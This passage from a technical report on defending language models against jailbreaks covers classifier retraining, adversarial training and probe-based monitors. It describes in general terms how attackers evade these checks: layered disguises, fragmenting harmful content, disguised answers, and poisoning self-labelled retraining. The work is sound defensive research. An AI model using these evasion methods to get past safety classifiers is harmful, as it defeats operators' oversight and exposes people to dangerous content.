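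E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

where N is the size of the model in billions of parameters and D the number of labelled examples. E(N) is a floor that more examples can't lower. The formulas give the following errors for two of the sizes tested.

| Labelled examples | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
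| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

With 10,000 examples, a defender using the smaller model could get a similar improvement from ten times as many examples or a model almost five times as large. With 100,000 examples, the smaller model is close to its minimum error, and only a larger model would help much. The formulas are typically off by about 0.03 for this family, so they are better for choosing between more data and a larger model than for predicting exact errors.

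Wu and Wei found the same pattern in four other model families and on five other tasks, including disguised harmful requests, though the numbers differed. On the original task, doubling model size lowered the floor by 7% to 24%, depending on the family. The laws may not apply to stand-alone classifiers like Sangfor's, because training a probe leaves the underlying model's weights unchanged, while Sangfor retrains all the weights.

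In comparisons, stand-alone classifiers generally improve only slightly with size. *UniGuard* (2026), which trains classifiers to work across input formats, reports only marginal improvements from 0.6 billion parameters to 4 or 8 billion. *TRACE* found that one 8-billion-parameter classifier consistently outperformed another of the same size built on the same family of language models, and suggests that the better classifier's larger training set may explain this. However, the two classifiers came from different developers and may differ in other ways.

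### A small patched classifier against larger ones

Ming and colleagues compared Sangfor's classifier, which has 1.7 billion parameters, with eight public classifiers of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, which they used without further training. They also repeated all six rounds of patching on three other base models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Each started from the same original data as Sangfor's classifier, which did not include the six new threats. The table gives F1 scores.

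| Threat | Best public classifier | 1.7 billion, unpatched | 8 billion, unpatched | 1.7 billion, after six patches | 8 billion, after six patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 93.39 | 72.68 | 88.48 | 96.24 | 97.15 |
| False territorial claims | 27.05 | 21.56 | 20.32 | 99.12 | 99.46 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 88.79 | 60.96 | 58.57 | 99.22 | 100.00 |
| Gambling | 84.24 | 52.42 | 47.51 | 98.20 | 98.88 |
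| Role-play | 86.59 | 84.13 | 85.52 | 97.87 | 98.68 |
| Mathematical notation | 78.35 | 57.95 | 69.74 | 97.00 | 98.43 |

The patched classifier beat every public one on all six threats, so detecting these threats didn't require a large model. But the public classifiers differ from Sangfor's in more than size. Some work mainly in English, while the test requests are mostly a mix of Chinese and English. The public classifiers' developers also may not have counted false territorial claims as harmful, since that category reflects the rules where Sangfor's customers operate.

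The unpatched 8-billion-parameter model is a fairer comparison because it had the same original training data. It did slightly worse than the smaller model on all three new subjects. Patching raised both models to at least 98. The original training data didn't cover these subjects, and extra parameters didn't make up for that.

The larger model did much better on classical Chinese before patching, but size probably doesn't explain this. Models with 2 and 3 billion parameters scored even higher, at 89.11 and 90.23. Ming and colleagues built the test set around requests that Sangfor's own classifier had misclassified, which puts that classifier at a disadvantage against any other.

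After six patches, the larger model led by less than one point on average in Sangfor's own tests. It did better on published attacks that use the same disguises. Its miss rates, converted from F1 scores, were 5% compared with the smaller model's 11% on classical Chinese, 1% compared with 6% on role-play, and 11% compared with 14% on logical notation. This fits Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models cope better with changed attacks. However, the model with 3 billion parameters missed only 8% of the attacks in logical notation, so the choice of base model may matter as much as size.

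All four models ended with scores above 95 on every new threat, so size wasn't a serious limit over six patches. If it became one, the smaller model should fall further behind with more patches. But on six general safety benchmarks, the average gap between the 1.7-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models shrank from 3.6 points before the patches to 2.6 afterwards. Nobody has published a similar comparison over a hundred patches.

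### The cost of allowing few false alarms

A classifier can rank requests almost perfectly and still miss many attacks if the operator accepts very few false alarms. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves of the same width, with averages three standard deviations apart. A random harmful request then scores above a random harmless one 98.3% of the time. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the classifier misses 9% of harmful requests. It misses 25% at a rate of 1%, and at 0.1%, the rate Cunningham and colleagues used to set their threshold, it misses 54%.

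The classifier's ranking error would have to fall from 1.7% to about 0.08% for it to miss only 9% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Even in the model family that improved fastest with size in Wu and Wei's tests, reaching that error through size alone would take a model roughly 2,000 times as large (about 11 doublings), if the trend held that far. Training on harmless requests that resemble attacks takes far fewer resources, and it accounted for most of the improvement from Sangfor's role-play patch.

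Differences in false alarms can also make a smaller classifier look better than it is. Young (2025) tested ten public classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* and reported that smaller versions beat larger ones in two families. In the Llama Guard 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter version judged 59.9% of prompts correctly, compared with 48.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

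The smaller version caught 57.6% of harmful prompts but blocked 35.9% of harmless ones, while the larger caught 21.8% and blocked 2.7%. About two thirds of the test prompts were harmful, which favours a classifier that blocks a lot. When harmful and harmless prompts are weighted equally, accuracy is nearly the same, at 60.9% for the smaller version and 59.6% for the larger. In the other family, ShieldGemma, the smaller version also caught more attacks, but with a similar false alarm rate, so threshold differences are less likely to explain that result.

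Limits on time also favour small classifiers. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one with 0.3 billion parameters that averages an F1 score of 87.7 on harmful prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best model tested, which has 7 billion. It responds up to 16.6 times faster than the larger classifiers in the paper's speed tests. Many operators would accept a score 1.7 points lower for that speed, especially if they send doubtful cases to a slower model.

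### Why new training can erase old skills

A patch can also damage a classifier's existing skills. Training changes the weights to reduce errors on the training examples, but older skills depend on the same weights. If the new data contains only Welsh fables, nothing in the training counteracts a change that makes the classifier worse at recognising role-play. Researchers call severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), a study of software that detects network attacks, traces the first report of it to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989.

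The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. A change that harms an old skill then increases the training error, so training tends to avoid it. A developer can instead limit how far training may change the existing weights, or add new weights for each task, though adding weights can make the classifier slower. Protecting old skills too much leaves a classifier unable to learn new attacks.

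Yang and colleagues used the last approach in AdaptiveGuard, which trains only a small set of added weights on each new attack. After all its updates, AdaptiveGuard had a median F1 score of 85% on its original kind of data, and the score varied by only about 0.4% during the updates. They also report 80% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. That gap alone doesn't show that AdaptiveGuard forgot less, because the two classifiers may have started with different scores.

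Sangfor's SESG uses the most thorough kind of replay, retraining on all past data, so each patch takes longer to train than the last. If training takes six hours on 200,000 records and each patch adds 2,500, training would take about 15 hours after 120 patches and almost four days after 1,140. Sangfor patches about seven threats a month, so by then each round of training would take nearly as long as the interval between patches.

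The total amount of training rises faster still. Over 120 patches, SESG would process about 42 million records, counting each record once per round, compared with 300,000 if it trained only on new examples. Combining several patches in one round would reduce this total. Replaying a fixed-size sample of old data would also reduce it, but the sample would contain fewer examples of each old threat as the number of threats grew.

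Ming and colleagues used the six general benchmarks to track forgetting outside the new threats. The table gives F1 scores for the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

| Benchmark | Original classifier | Lowest score after any patch | After six patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.29 | 86.26 | 88.46 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.52 | 85.82 | 86.60 |
| XSTest | 79.74 | 80.86 | 82.68 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 77.00 | 73.76 | 76.76 |
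| CHiSafetyBench | 88.54 | 88.54 | 91.55 |
| S-Eval | 93.72 | 91.11 | 94.70 |

Five of the six scores ended higher than they began, and the average rose by 1.5 points. In the gambling round, the score on OpenAI's moderation set fell from 77.75 to 73.76, while the scores on CHiSafetyBench and S-Eval rose by about 3 and 2 points, respectively. The moderation score recovered to 76.95 in the next round, which targeted role-play, and ended at 76.76. The dip may have come from the gambling data or from chance differences between training runs.

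The results are good evidence that six patches caused no lasting general decline. They don't show how much forgetting the retraining prevented, because Ming and colleagues didn't train a comparison version on new examples alone. SESG's release rule doesn't cover these benchmarks, and even if it did, its 5-point limit would have allowed the gambling version to be released.

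## Repeated retraining against attackers who adapt

Sangfor's six patches remained effective against the threats they targeted, but every round used the same test sets. Real attackers change their methods. Many copy whatever disguise is popular that month, while others probe a particular classifier until they find something it misses. Regular retraining works much better against the first group than the second.

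### Attacks that change with fashion

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how quickly a classifier goes out of date when nobody is trying to beat it. They collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. People wrote the jailbreaks by hand, and each uses a template that works with many harmful requests.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were reconstructed. The researchers recovered old copies of a website where users shared and voted on templates, then used the votes to simulate which templates people would have chosen each day. Those 3,000 prompts contain only 76 different templates, so the dataset is much less varied than its size suggests.

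A classifier trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Piet and colleagues then retrained it every week on all the data so far. People labelled only the first month's data. After that, the current classifier labelled each week's new prompts, and the next version trained on those labels as if they were correct.

Over the whole period, weekly retraining cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on correct labels for every prompt also gave 0.3%, so human labelling after the first month would have made almost no difference to the miss rate.

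### Why a classifier can sometimes label its own training data

Retraining a classifier on its own verdicts can work as long as each change in the attacks is small enough for the current classifier to label most of the new ones correctly. Suppose the book club's classifier recognises Welsh fables, and members start writing their fables in rhyme. The classifier still recognises the fable, so it labels the rhymed version harmful, and retraining teaches it what rhymed versions look like. If members later drop the fable and keep the rhyme, the retrained classifier is more likely to catch them than the old one.

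This process fails against a completely new attack method, because the classifier labels the new attacks harmless and retraining then reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues tested their retrained classifier on two automated attacks unlike anything in the dataset. It caught only 10% of the prompts that drew a harmful answer in one attack and 14% in the other.

Self-labelling also did much worse when people labelled only one week of data at the start. The table gives miss rates at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. Without retraining, the miss rate was 4.5%.

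| Retraining | With human labels | With the classifier's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Every month | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Every two months | 0.4% | 4.5% |

Retraining the classifier each month on its own labels barely improved it, because the attacks had changed too much between rounds. At a looser false alarm rate of 1%, the retrained classifier did slightly worse than one that was never retrained. The researchers ran these comparisons only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

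A smaller model had the same problem even with a full month of human labels. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a classifier about a third of the size missed 6.5% of attacks without retraining, 5.4% after training on its own labels and 0.3% after training on human ones. The small model had enough capacity to learn the new attacks, but its own labels weren't accurate enough to train it well.

This also limits how much data a developer can discard. When Piet and colleagues retrained only on the half of the data that the classifier was least sure about, the miss rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. SESG keeps every hard example and does well, but its labels come from requests that staff have judged. A classifier's own labels are most likely to be wrong on the examples it finds hard.

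The study assumes that attackers don't know about the classifier or don't design attacks to get past it. An attacker who did both could use the weekly updates to train the classifier to treat some attacks as harmless. Self-labelling is therefore an easy way to keep up with changes in common attacks, but it is risky against a determined attacker.

### Corrections from outside the classifier

A classifier can learn from the attacks it misses only if something else labels them. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that gets these labels from the guarded model's behaviour. When the model's answer looks harmful, the monitor separates the disguise from the request and tries the same disguise on ten other harmful requests. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor flags the disguise as a general-purpose jailbreak.

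This monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the two new methods, compared with 10% and 14% for the retrained classifier. On the main dataset it did worse than the classifier, missing 4.1% of successful attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. It also acts only after the guarded model has produced a harmful answer. It is better suited to finding new training examples than to blocking requests, and Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts.

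*GuardrailAgent* (2026) uses a similar source of corrections. When its input check misses a jailbreak but its output check catches it, the system stores the prompt for a later update. Both methods depend on a harmful answer being easier to recognise than the request that produced it. They would be less useful against the attacks Cunningham and colleagues studied, where the answer is disguised too.

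An operator can also watch for signs that the classifier's own labels have become unreliable. The detector in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) monitors the whole stream of incoming attacks and signals when the mix has changed enough to need a new category or threshold. The operator could then pause self-labelling until staff have reviewed the new attacks.

### Training against an opponent that also changes

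A defender can also search for new attacks instead of waiting for them. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier, DARWIN-Guard, against an automated attacker that keeps adding to its collection of disguises. The classifier started as the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and went through 20 rounds of training. Each round continued from the previous version, whereas SESG starts again from the base model.

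In each round, the attacker tries up to 20 times to disguise a request so that the current classifier misjudges it, either by letting a harmful request through or by flagging a harmless one. If every attempt fails, the last one goes into the training data anyway. Another language model discards any version whose meaning has changed. The rest keep the labels of the original requests, so the classifier's mistakes don't become training labels.

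The training then minimises a loss with two parts:

L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, x̃, y)] + λ E[ℓ(θ, x, y)]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, x is the original request, x̃ its disguised version, y the correct label, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong or unsure verdict. E is the average over the training requests. The first part trains the classifier on disguised requests, and the second keeps it accurate on plain ones. Qi and colleagues set λ to 1, so the two parts count equally.

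The formula of Mądry and colleagues requires finding the worst possible disguise of a sentence. Nobody can check every disguise, so DARWIN-Guard uses the worst one it finds in a short search. A disguise that the automated attacker never finds doesn't enter the training data, however damaging it might be.

### The need for disguised harmless requests

Each round used 500 examples, half disguised and half plain, and 90% of each half was harmless. Over all 20 rounds, the classifier trained on only 500 disguised harmful requests, compared with about 2,000 harmful examples in the batch for a single SESG patch.

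Qi and colleagues trained two other versions to find out what the harmless requests contributed. The table gives the share of harmless requests that each version let through on two test sets. One contains requests on sensitive subjects, and the other contains everyday questions about how physical objects work.

| Training data | Sensitive subjects | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and disguised harmless requests | 80.0% | 98.8% |
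| Plain harmless requests only | 59.0% | 81.5% |
| No harmless requests | 25.0% | 58.2% |

Leaving out the disguised harmless requests raised false alarms on sensitive subjects from 20% to 41%. The effect on everyday questions is more surprising, because these weren't disguised. But they came with a list of possible answers, so the classifier may have learned to flag any unusual format.

Both other versions caught more harmful requests than the full one, so a developer who looked only at the miss rate would have chosen one of them. However, the last version also blocked about four in ten everyday questions.

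### How much the changing opponent adds

Qi and colleagues compared DARWIN-Guard with four versions trained on less adaptive attacks. Every version had the same number of examples and the same attack budget. The figures are averages over nine sets of harmful requests.

| Attacks used in training | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| One fixed set of examples from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New examples each round, from a fixed pool of 100 disguises | 90.3% |
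| New examples each round, from a fixed pool of 200 disguises | 92.5% |
| Growing pool, without feedback from the classifier | 91.7% |
| Growing pool, with feedback from the classifier | 95.0% |

The fixed examples and the fixed pool of 200 came from equally advanced attackers, so the 2.9-point difference between them suggests how much aiming new examples at the current classifier helps. Letting the pool grow in response to the classifier lowered the miss rate by another 2.5 points. Together, these changes cut the miss rate from 10.4% to 5.0%.

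The comparison doesn't include each version's false alarm rate, so part of the difference could come from how readily each version blocks. The nine test sets are fixed, so they don't adapt to the classifier. DARWIN-Guard's average was about 10 points higher than the original Qwen3Guard's, but about 40% of that gain came from a single test set, where the catch rate rose from 52% to 90%.

A test on unseen attack families gives a better idea of transfer. Qi and colleagues kept some families, defined by underlying method instead of wording, out of every stage of training. They combined 30 disguises from these families with 100 harmful requests. As the training pool grew from 50 disguises to 200, the share of these attacks that got through fell from 54% to 26%. It was still 49% for the version with a fixed pool of 50, and 38% for the version whose pool grew without feedback.

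The version with the fixed pool shows that most of the improvement didn't come simply from training for longer. More varied attacks helped, and so did choosing them in response to the classifier's mistakes. This supports Dabas and colleagues' argument that training on varied combinations protects against new attacks. The result is also more encouraging than the small gains SESG's patches produced on other threats, though SESG trained on only a few.

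An attacker with a 26% success rate can still succeed often by trying again. If each of five disguises had an independent 26% chance with the same request, at least one would get through 78% of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, which would lower that figure, but the attackers in this test also couldn't learn from failure, because the researchers generated the attacks once and used the same set against every version.

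Qi and colleagues ran saved versions of the adapting attacker against saved versions of the classifier. Later classifiers resisted earlier attackers better, while later attackers did better against earlier classifiers, with a success rate of 84% in one case. The researchers conclude that the defence has to keep changing as the attacker adapts.

### Letting attackers respond to the finished defence

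*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that most of 12 defences with near-zero attack success in their original tests failed against attackers who adapted to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar problem in prompt injection defences, where some of those that did best on fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used 40 cases in which the undefended model was vulnerable, so the 50% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

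An adaptive test can measure how much work an attack takes as well as how often it succeeds. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used such a test on a classifier that blocked story continuations in which a character gets injured. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, which is small by current standards, but the test's design is still useful.

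The researchers trained the classifier in three rounds. Contractors first wrote examples that it missed, a language model then paraphrased those examples, and finally contractors used a tool that suggested word changes likely to fool the classifier. Afterwards, the contractors attacked both the original and final classifiers.

| Average time to find a new failure | Original classifier | Final classifier |
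|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining roughly doubled the work an attack took, but this estimate is imprecise because there were few attacks. For attacks made without the tool, the increase could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5-fold to 3.5-fold. The contractors' examples also became less blatant, and more of the injuries in them were only implied.

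Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining failures had been there from the start. Retraining had removed the failures that were easiest to find rather than simply replacing old weaknesses with new ones, and attackers had to search harder for the rest.

An ordinary test on typical text would not have revealed this progress. On about 100,000 new story passages, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries, even though the final one took attackers twice as long to fool.

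The experiment made the defender's job easier in two ways. The classifier had trained on examples of both kinds of attack used in the final test, so the doubling was measured only on familiar methods. It also blocked about a quarter of harmless passages. That matters little in a story generator, which can write another continuation, but a chatbot that blocked a quarter of harmless requests would lose users.

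### Go programs and a known losing pattern

The board game Go should be a good place to build a robust defence because the best programs play far better than people, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and a computer can check who won. There are also no harmless users to block by mistake. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied whether KataGo, a leading open-source program, could learn to withstand attacks on one known weakness.

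KataGo often misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. An earlier attacker program exploited this to win 97% of its games, even though it played so badly otherwise that amateurs could beat it. KataGo's developer then added positions with such rings to the training data, and the patched version never lost to that attacker.

Tseng and colleagues then let the attacker train against the patched version. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% back to 92%, with only a slight change in strategy and 8% as much computing power as the defence had used. The developer added positions from newer attacks in February 2024, but another variant won 56% of its games against the version from May. To a person, these variants look much alike and are equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

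The researchers also ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train. Each new defender usually beat the attacker from the round before, often in more than 95% of games. But the last attacker won 42% of its games against the last defender, even when the defender searched very deeply before each move. A separate attacker, which hadn't trained against any of the earlier defenders, won 81% of its games when the defender searched to a moderate depth. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, including the defender's original training at Go.

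The nine rounds did help, since that separate attacker won only 4% of its games when the defender used eight times as much search. A safety classifier's operator might similarly get more protection by using more computing power on suspicious requests.

In this experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Defending against any fixed attack took little, so the defender's progress depended mainly on how fast it could find new ones. SESG similarly automates most of the patch but leaves staff to discover new disguises.

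Attackers of a commercial chatbot usually have a harder task than those in the Go experiments, who could play against an unchanging copy of the program for as long as they liked. A chatbot's operator can notice repeated attempts, suspend accounts and update the classifier while attackers are still searching for a weakness. The Go results therefore support the claim that narrow patches don't teach a general rule more strongly than the claim that an active defender must lose.

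### When a higher cost is enough

A defender doesn't have to remove every weakness if finding one takes more effort than it is worth to the attacker. Increasing the time needed from 20 minutes to 44 might discourage a curious user, but it wouldn't stop someone who had planned a crime for months. Some recent defences have increased the effort required much further.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same comparison. The institute has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

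The effort also depends on the subject. Davies gives about 5 hours for help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers seem to protect most against the intents they consider most dangerous. The defender in Wu and colleagues' game does the same when an intent's weight includes its importance.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports the dollar cost of finding universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic parts and built a toolkit that recombines them, which makes this one of the most direct tests of defences against combined skills. Finding a universal jailbreak cost less than $300 for Grok 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol,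 and estimated that finding one with their toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks can be a misleading measure of cost, because an attacker may need only one. If a team spends $900 finding its first jailbreak and $100 finding 99 slight variations, the average is $10 per jailbreak, but an attacker starting from nothing would still have to spend about $900.

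The $14,000 estimate applies to attackers who use this toolkit without much skill. FAR.AI held back some attacks, and on some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The figure reflects all of each model's defences, so it doesn't show how much classifier retraining contributed. But it does show that attackers can't always get through by cheaply recombining familiar skills.

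How long an attack keeps working matters as much as the cost of finding it. If an attack costs $14,000 to find and the operator patches it after one day, the attacker has paid $14,000 for a day of access. If the patch takes 30 days, the cost falls to about $470 a day, and if 100 people share the attack, each pays less than $5 a day. Even with patches as fast as SESG's, the operator could lose much of the benefit by discovering attacks slowly.

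Anthropic has proposed judging the severity of a jailbreak by four criteria. Two concern what the attacker gains: how far the jailbreak goes beyond what other tools already offer, and how many harmful tasks it works for. The other two concern how soon it could do damage: how much effort it takes to use in a real attack, and how easily other people can obtain it. A jailbreak that rates as low severity on all four could go unfixed for a while without doing much harm.

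The technique that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026 was fairly minor by the first criterion. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. The patch therefore took away little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere, and it caused more false alarms for honest programmers. Patching a reported gap can be a poor use of defence resources when a weaker model offers the same help.

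Making attacks harder works best when an attacker needs many answers over a long period, because the operator then has time to notice and respond. Peng and colleagues warn that it is much less reassuring when one answer could do great damage. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates people finding jailbreaks after release and sharing them with novices. In its worst case, a new attack defeats the safeguards completely and the developer has no patch. The developer can still keep the risk low by restricting access to the model before the novices get the help they need.

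## Defences that do not name the combination in advance

Patches like Sangfor's start from a disguise that someone has already found. Other defences rely on something that many disguises share, such as the harmful content behind them or their unusual appearance, so in principle they can stop a combination that nobody has listed.

### Training from rules about content

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a constitution, a written list of what the guarded model may and may not help with. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, gives an example that allows explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for both the allowed and the forbidden categories. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases these examples, rewrites them in the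 style of known attacks, and combines such changes. An automated attacker generates more examples.

Anthropic therefore does name some disguises in advance. But SESG adds one disguise per round, while Anthropic's method covers many at once and deliberately mixes them, which should teach the classifier to label by content rather than style. If the rules omit a harmful subject, the method doesn't protect against it in any disguise until someone adds the subject and generates new data.

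Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that got answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict to use.

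In the best reports, attackers mostly reworded the questions until they seemed innocent, or drew out very long answers that happened to contain what the automated grader checked for. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these attackers exploited the grading more than the classifiers. Still, innocent rewording is a real difficulty for any rule about content, because the same facts can be useful to both a student and a poisoner.

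A later version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and more style variations. The researchers tested it on the topic of chemical weapons with attacks that combined basic disguises, including 5,681 attempts that used disguises absent from the training variations. According to Anthropic, about 86% of attacks succeeded against a model with safety training alone, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

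This result is some of the best evidence that varied training transfers to new disguises within one subject. It may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in the same collection. They found that adding more kinds of variation to the training data generally improved detection, which fits Dabas and colleagues' argument about varied combinations.

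### Letting the classifier see both sides

Anthropic reports that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own implementation of the design, attackers found four that got the model to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The weaknesses fell into the two classes described in the first section: harmful material split into fragments, and disguised answers.

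Cunningham and colleagues had the classifier read the answer together with the request, rather than patching each class of attack with new examples. If a member of the book club asks for the novel's ending with vegetables in place of the characters, the answer alone is a story about vegetables, but read with the request it gives away the ending. Fragments also become easier to spot once the guarded model starts to reassemble them in its answer.

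The researchers reused their existing input classifier as the exchange classifier, without special training. Any gain therefore came from giving it the whole exchange or from using a larger model to check the answers.

The researchers later built two versions that use less compute. The table compares all four systems. Here, a "serious weakness" is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

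| System | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers needed about 53,000 attempts per serious weakness against the first system and 198,000 against the last. But the counts are small, and if the two systems were equally easy to break, the last would still do this well about 15% of the time by luck. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between tests. The last system is probably the most robust of the four, but the size of its advantage is unclear from these numbers.

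Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. They also found none for the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Finding no universal jailbreak in a bounty programme is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

The improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first generation with 0.05% for the final system, a drop of 87%. But the 0.38% comes from an earlier version and a sample of 5,000 conversations. The first-generation system in the table refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The reduction in extra computation is large on either comparison, and Anthropic puts the final system's figure at about 1%, down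 from 23.7%.

### Why two stages and a probe cost so little

When a cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a better one, its false alarms cost some computing power but don't annoy users. The operator can therefore set its threshold low. In the first two-stage system, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the better one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the better classifier on everything costs 1, this arrangement costs

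1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43

and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The obvious next step was to find a cheaper first stage.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with the linear probe. At each token t, its weighted sum is

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

where ψₜ stands for the guarded model's internal numbers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For a guarded model with 27 billion parameters, this would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion. The probe is practically free, and it passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total cost falls from 0.43 to about 0.055. That agrees with the eightfold saving the researchers report.

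Training the probe is harder than the formula suggests, because each label describes a whole exchange. A harmful exchange can begin with several innocent sentences, and a probe that learned to flag them would also flag harmless conversations that begin the same way. The researchers average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is that average. Training therefore gives little weight to innocent openings, which have low scores, and strongly corrects confident false alarms in harmless exchanges, which have high scores.

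The probe let through roughly 1.4% of the harmful exchanges in a set of about 7,000 stored from earlier attacks. Averaging its score with a separate classifier's worked better than using either alone, because the two made different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the separate classifiers did.

Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal state than its final answer. A stored set of attacks can't test this, since nobody adjusted those attacks to fool the probe. The bounty programme is a better test, but it covers the probe and the classifier together. A probe works only with the guarded model it was trained on, so each new model needs its own probe.

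### Learning only what normal requests look like

Constitutional Classifiers still need examples of harm. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) try to do without them. Their detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe texts and flags any text that differs enough from them. They reason that an attacker has to depart from ordinary language to get past a model's defences. If so, a combination of several skills should stand out at least as much as a single skill.

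T3 measures similarity with embedding models, as SESG's novelty score does, but it uses three of them. For each model, it compares a new text y with the safe examples in four ways. One is to check whether there is any safe example x for which

distance(y, x) < rₖ(x)

where rₖ(x) is the distance from x to its k-th nearest safe neighbour. In a region crowded with safe examples, these distances are short, and a new text has to be very close to one of them to pass. A second model learns which values of the twelve resulting measures are normal for safe text. SESG's score only alerts staff, whereas T3 decides what to block.

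Ganguly and colleagues report the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the harmful examples in each test set. Ranges in the table cover two versions of the detector.

| Source of the harmful examples | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 2.0–2.5% |
| HILL (harmful requests rewritten as study questions) | 4.4% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 16–17% |
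| HASOC (hate speech) | 19–20% |
| OR-Bench (borderline requests) | 22–25% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 45–54% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 59–67% |
| XSTest (requests with similar harmless counterparts) | 81–88% |

An operator can't choose a different threshold for each kind of attack, because they don't know the kind beforehand. To catch 95% of requests like those in HarmBench, the operator would have to block more than half of the harmless requests in the test. Even a 2% false-alarm rate would block about 200 of the 9,900 harmless requests in the first section's example, compared with about ten at Anthropic's 0.1%.

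T3 did far better than the other classifiers on several test sets, especially those with offensive posts. But a version of Llama Guard with 1 billion parameters had a false alarm rate of 36% on HarmBench. This suggests that T3 is weakest when a harmful request looks like an ordinary one. The same weakness kept AdaptiveGuard from reacting to dangerous safety advice.

The low rates may also overstate how well T3 recognises harm. The harmful texts came from each test set, while the harmless ones came from the same kind of collection as the training data, mostly instructions to a chatbot. T3 could separate an offensive post from a harmless instruction by the type of text alone, so a fairer test would use harmless posts.

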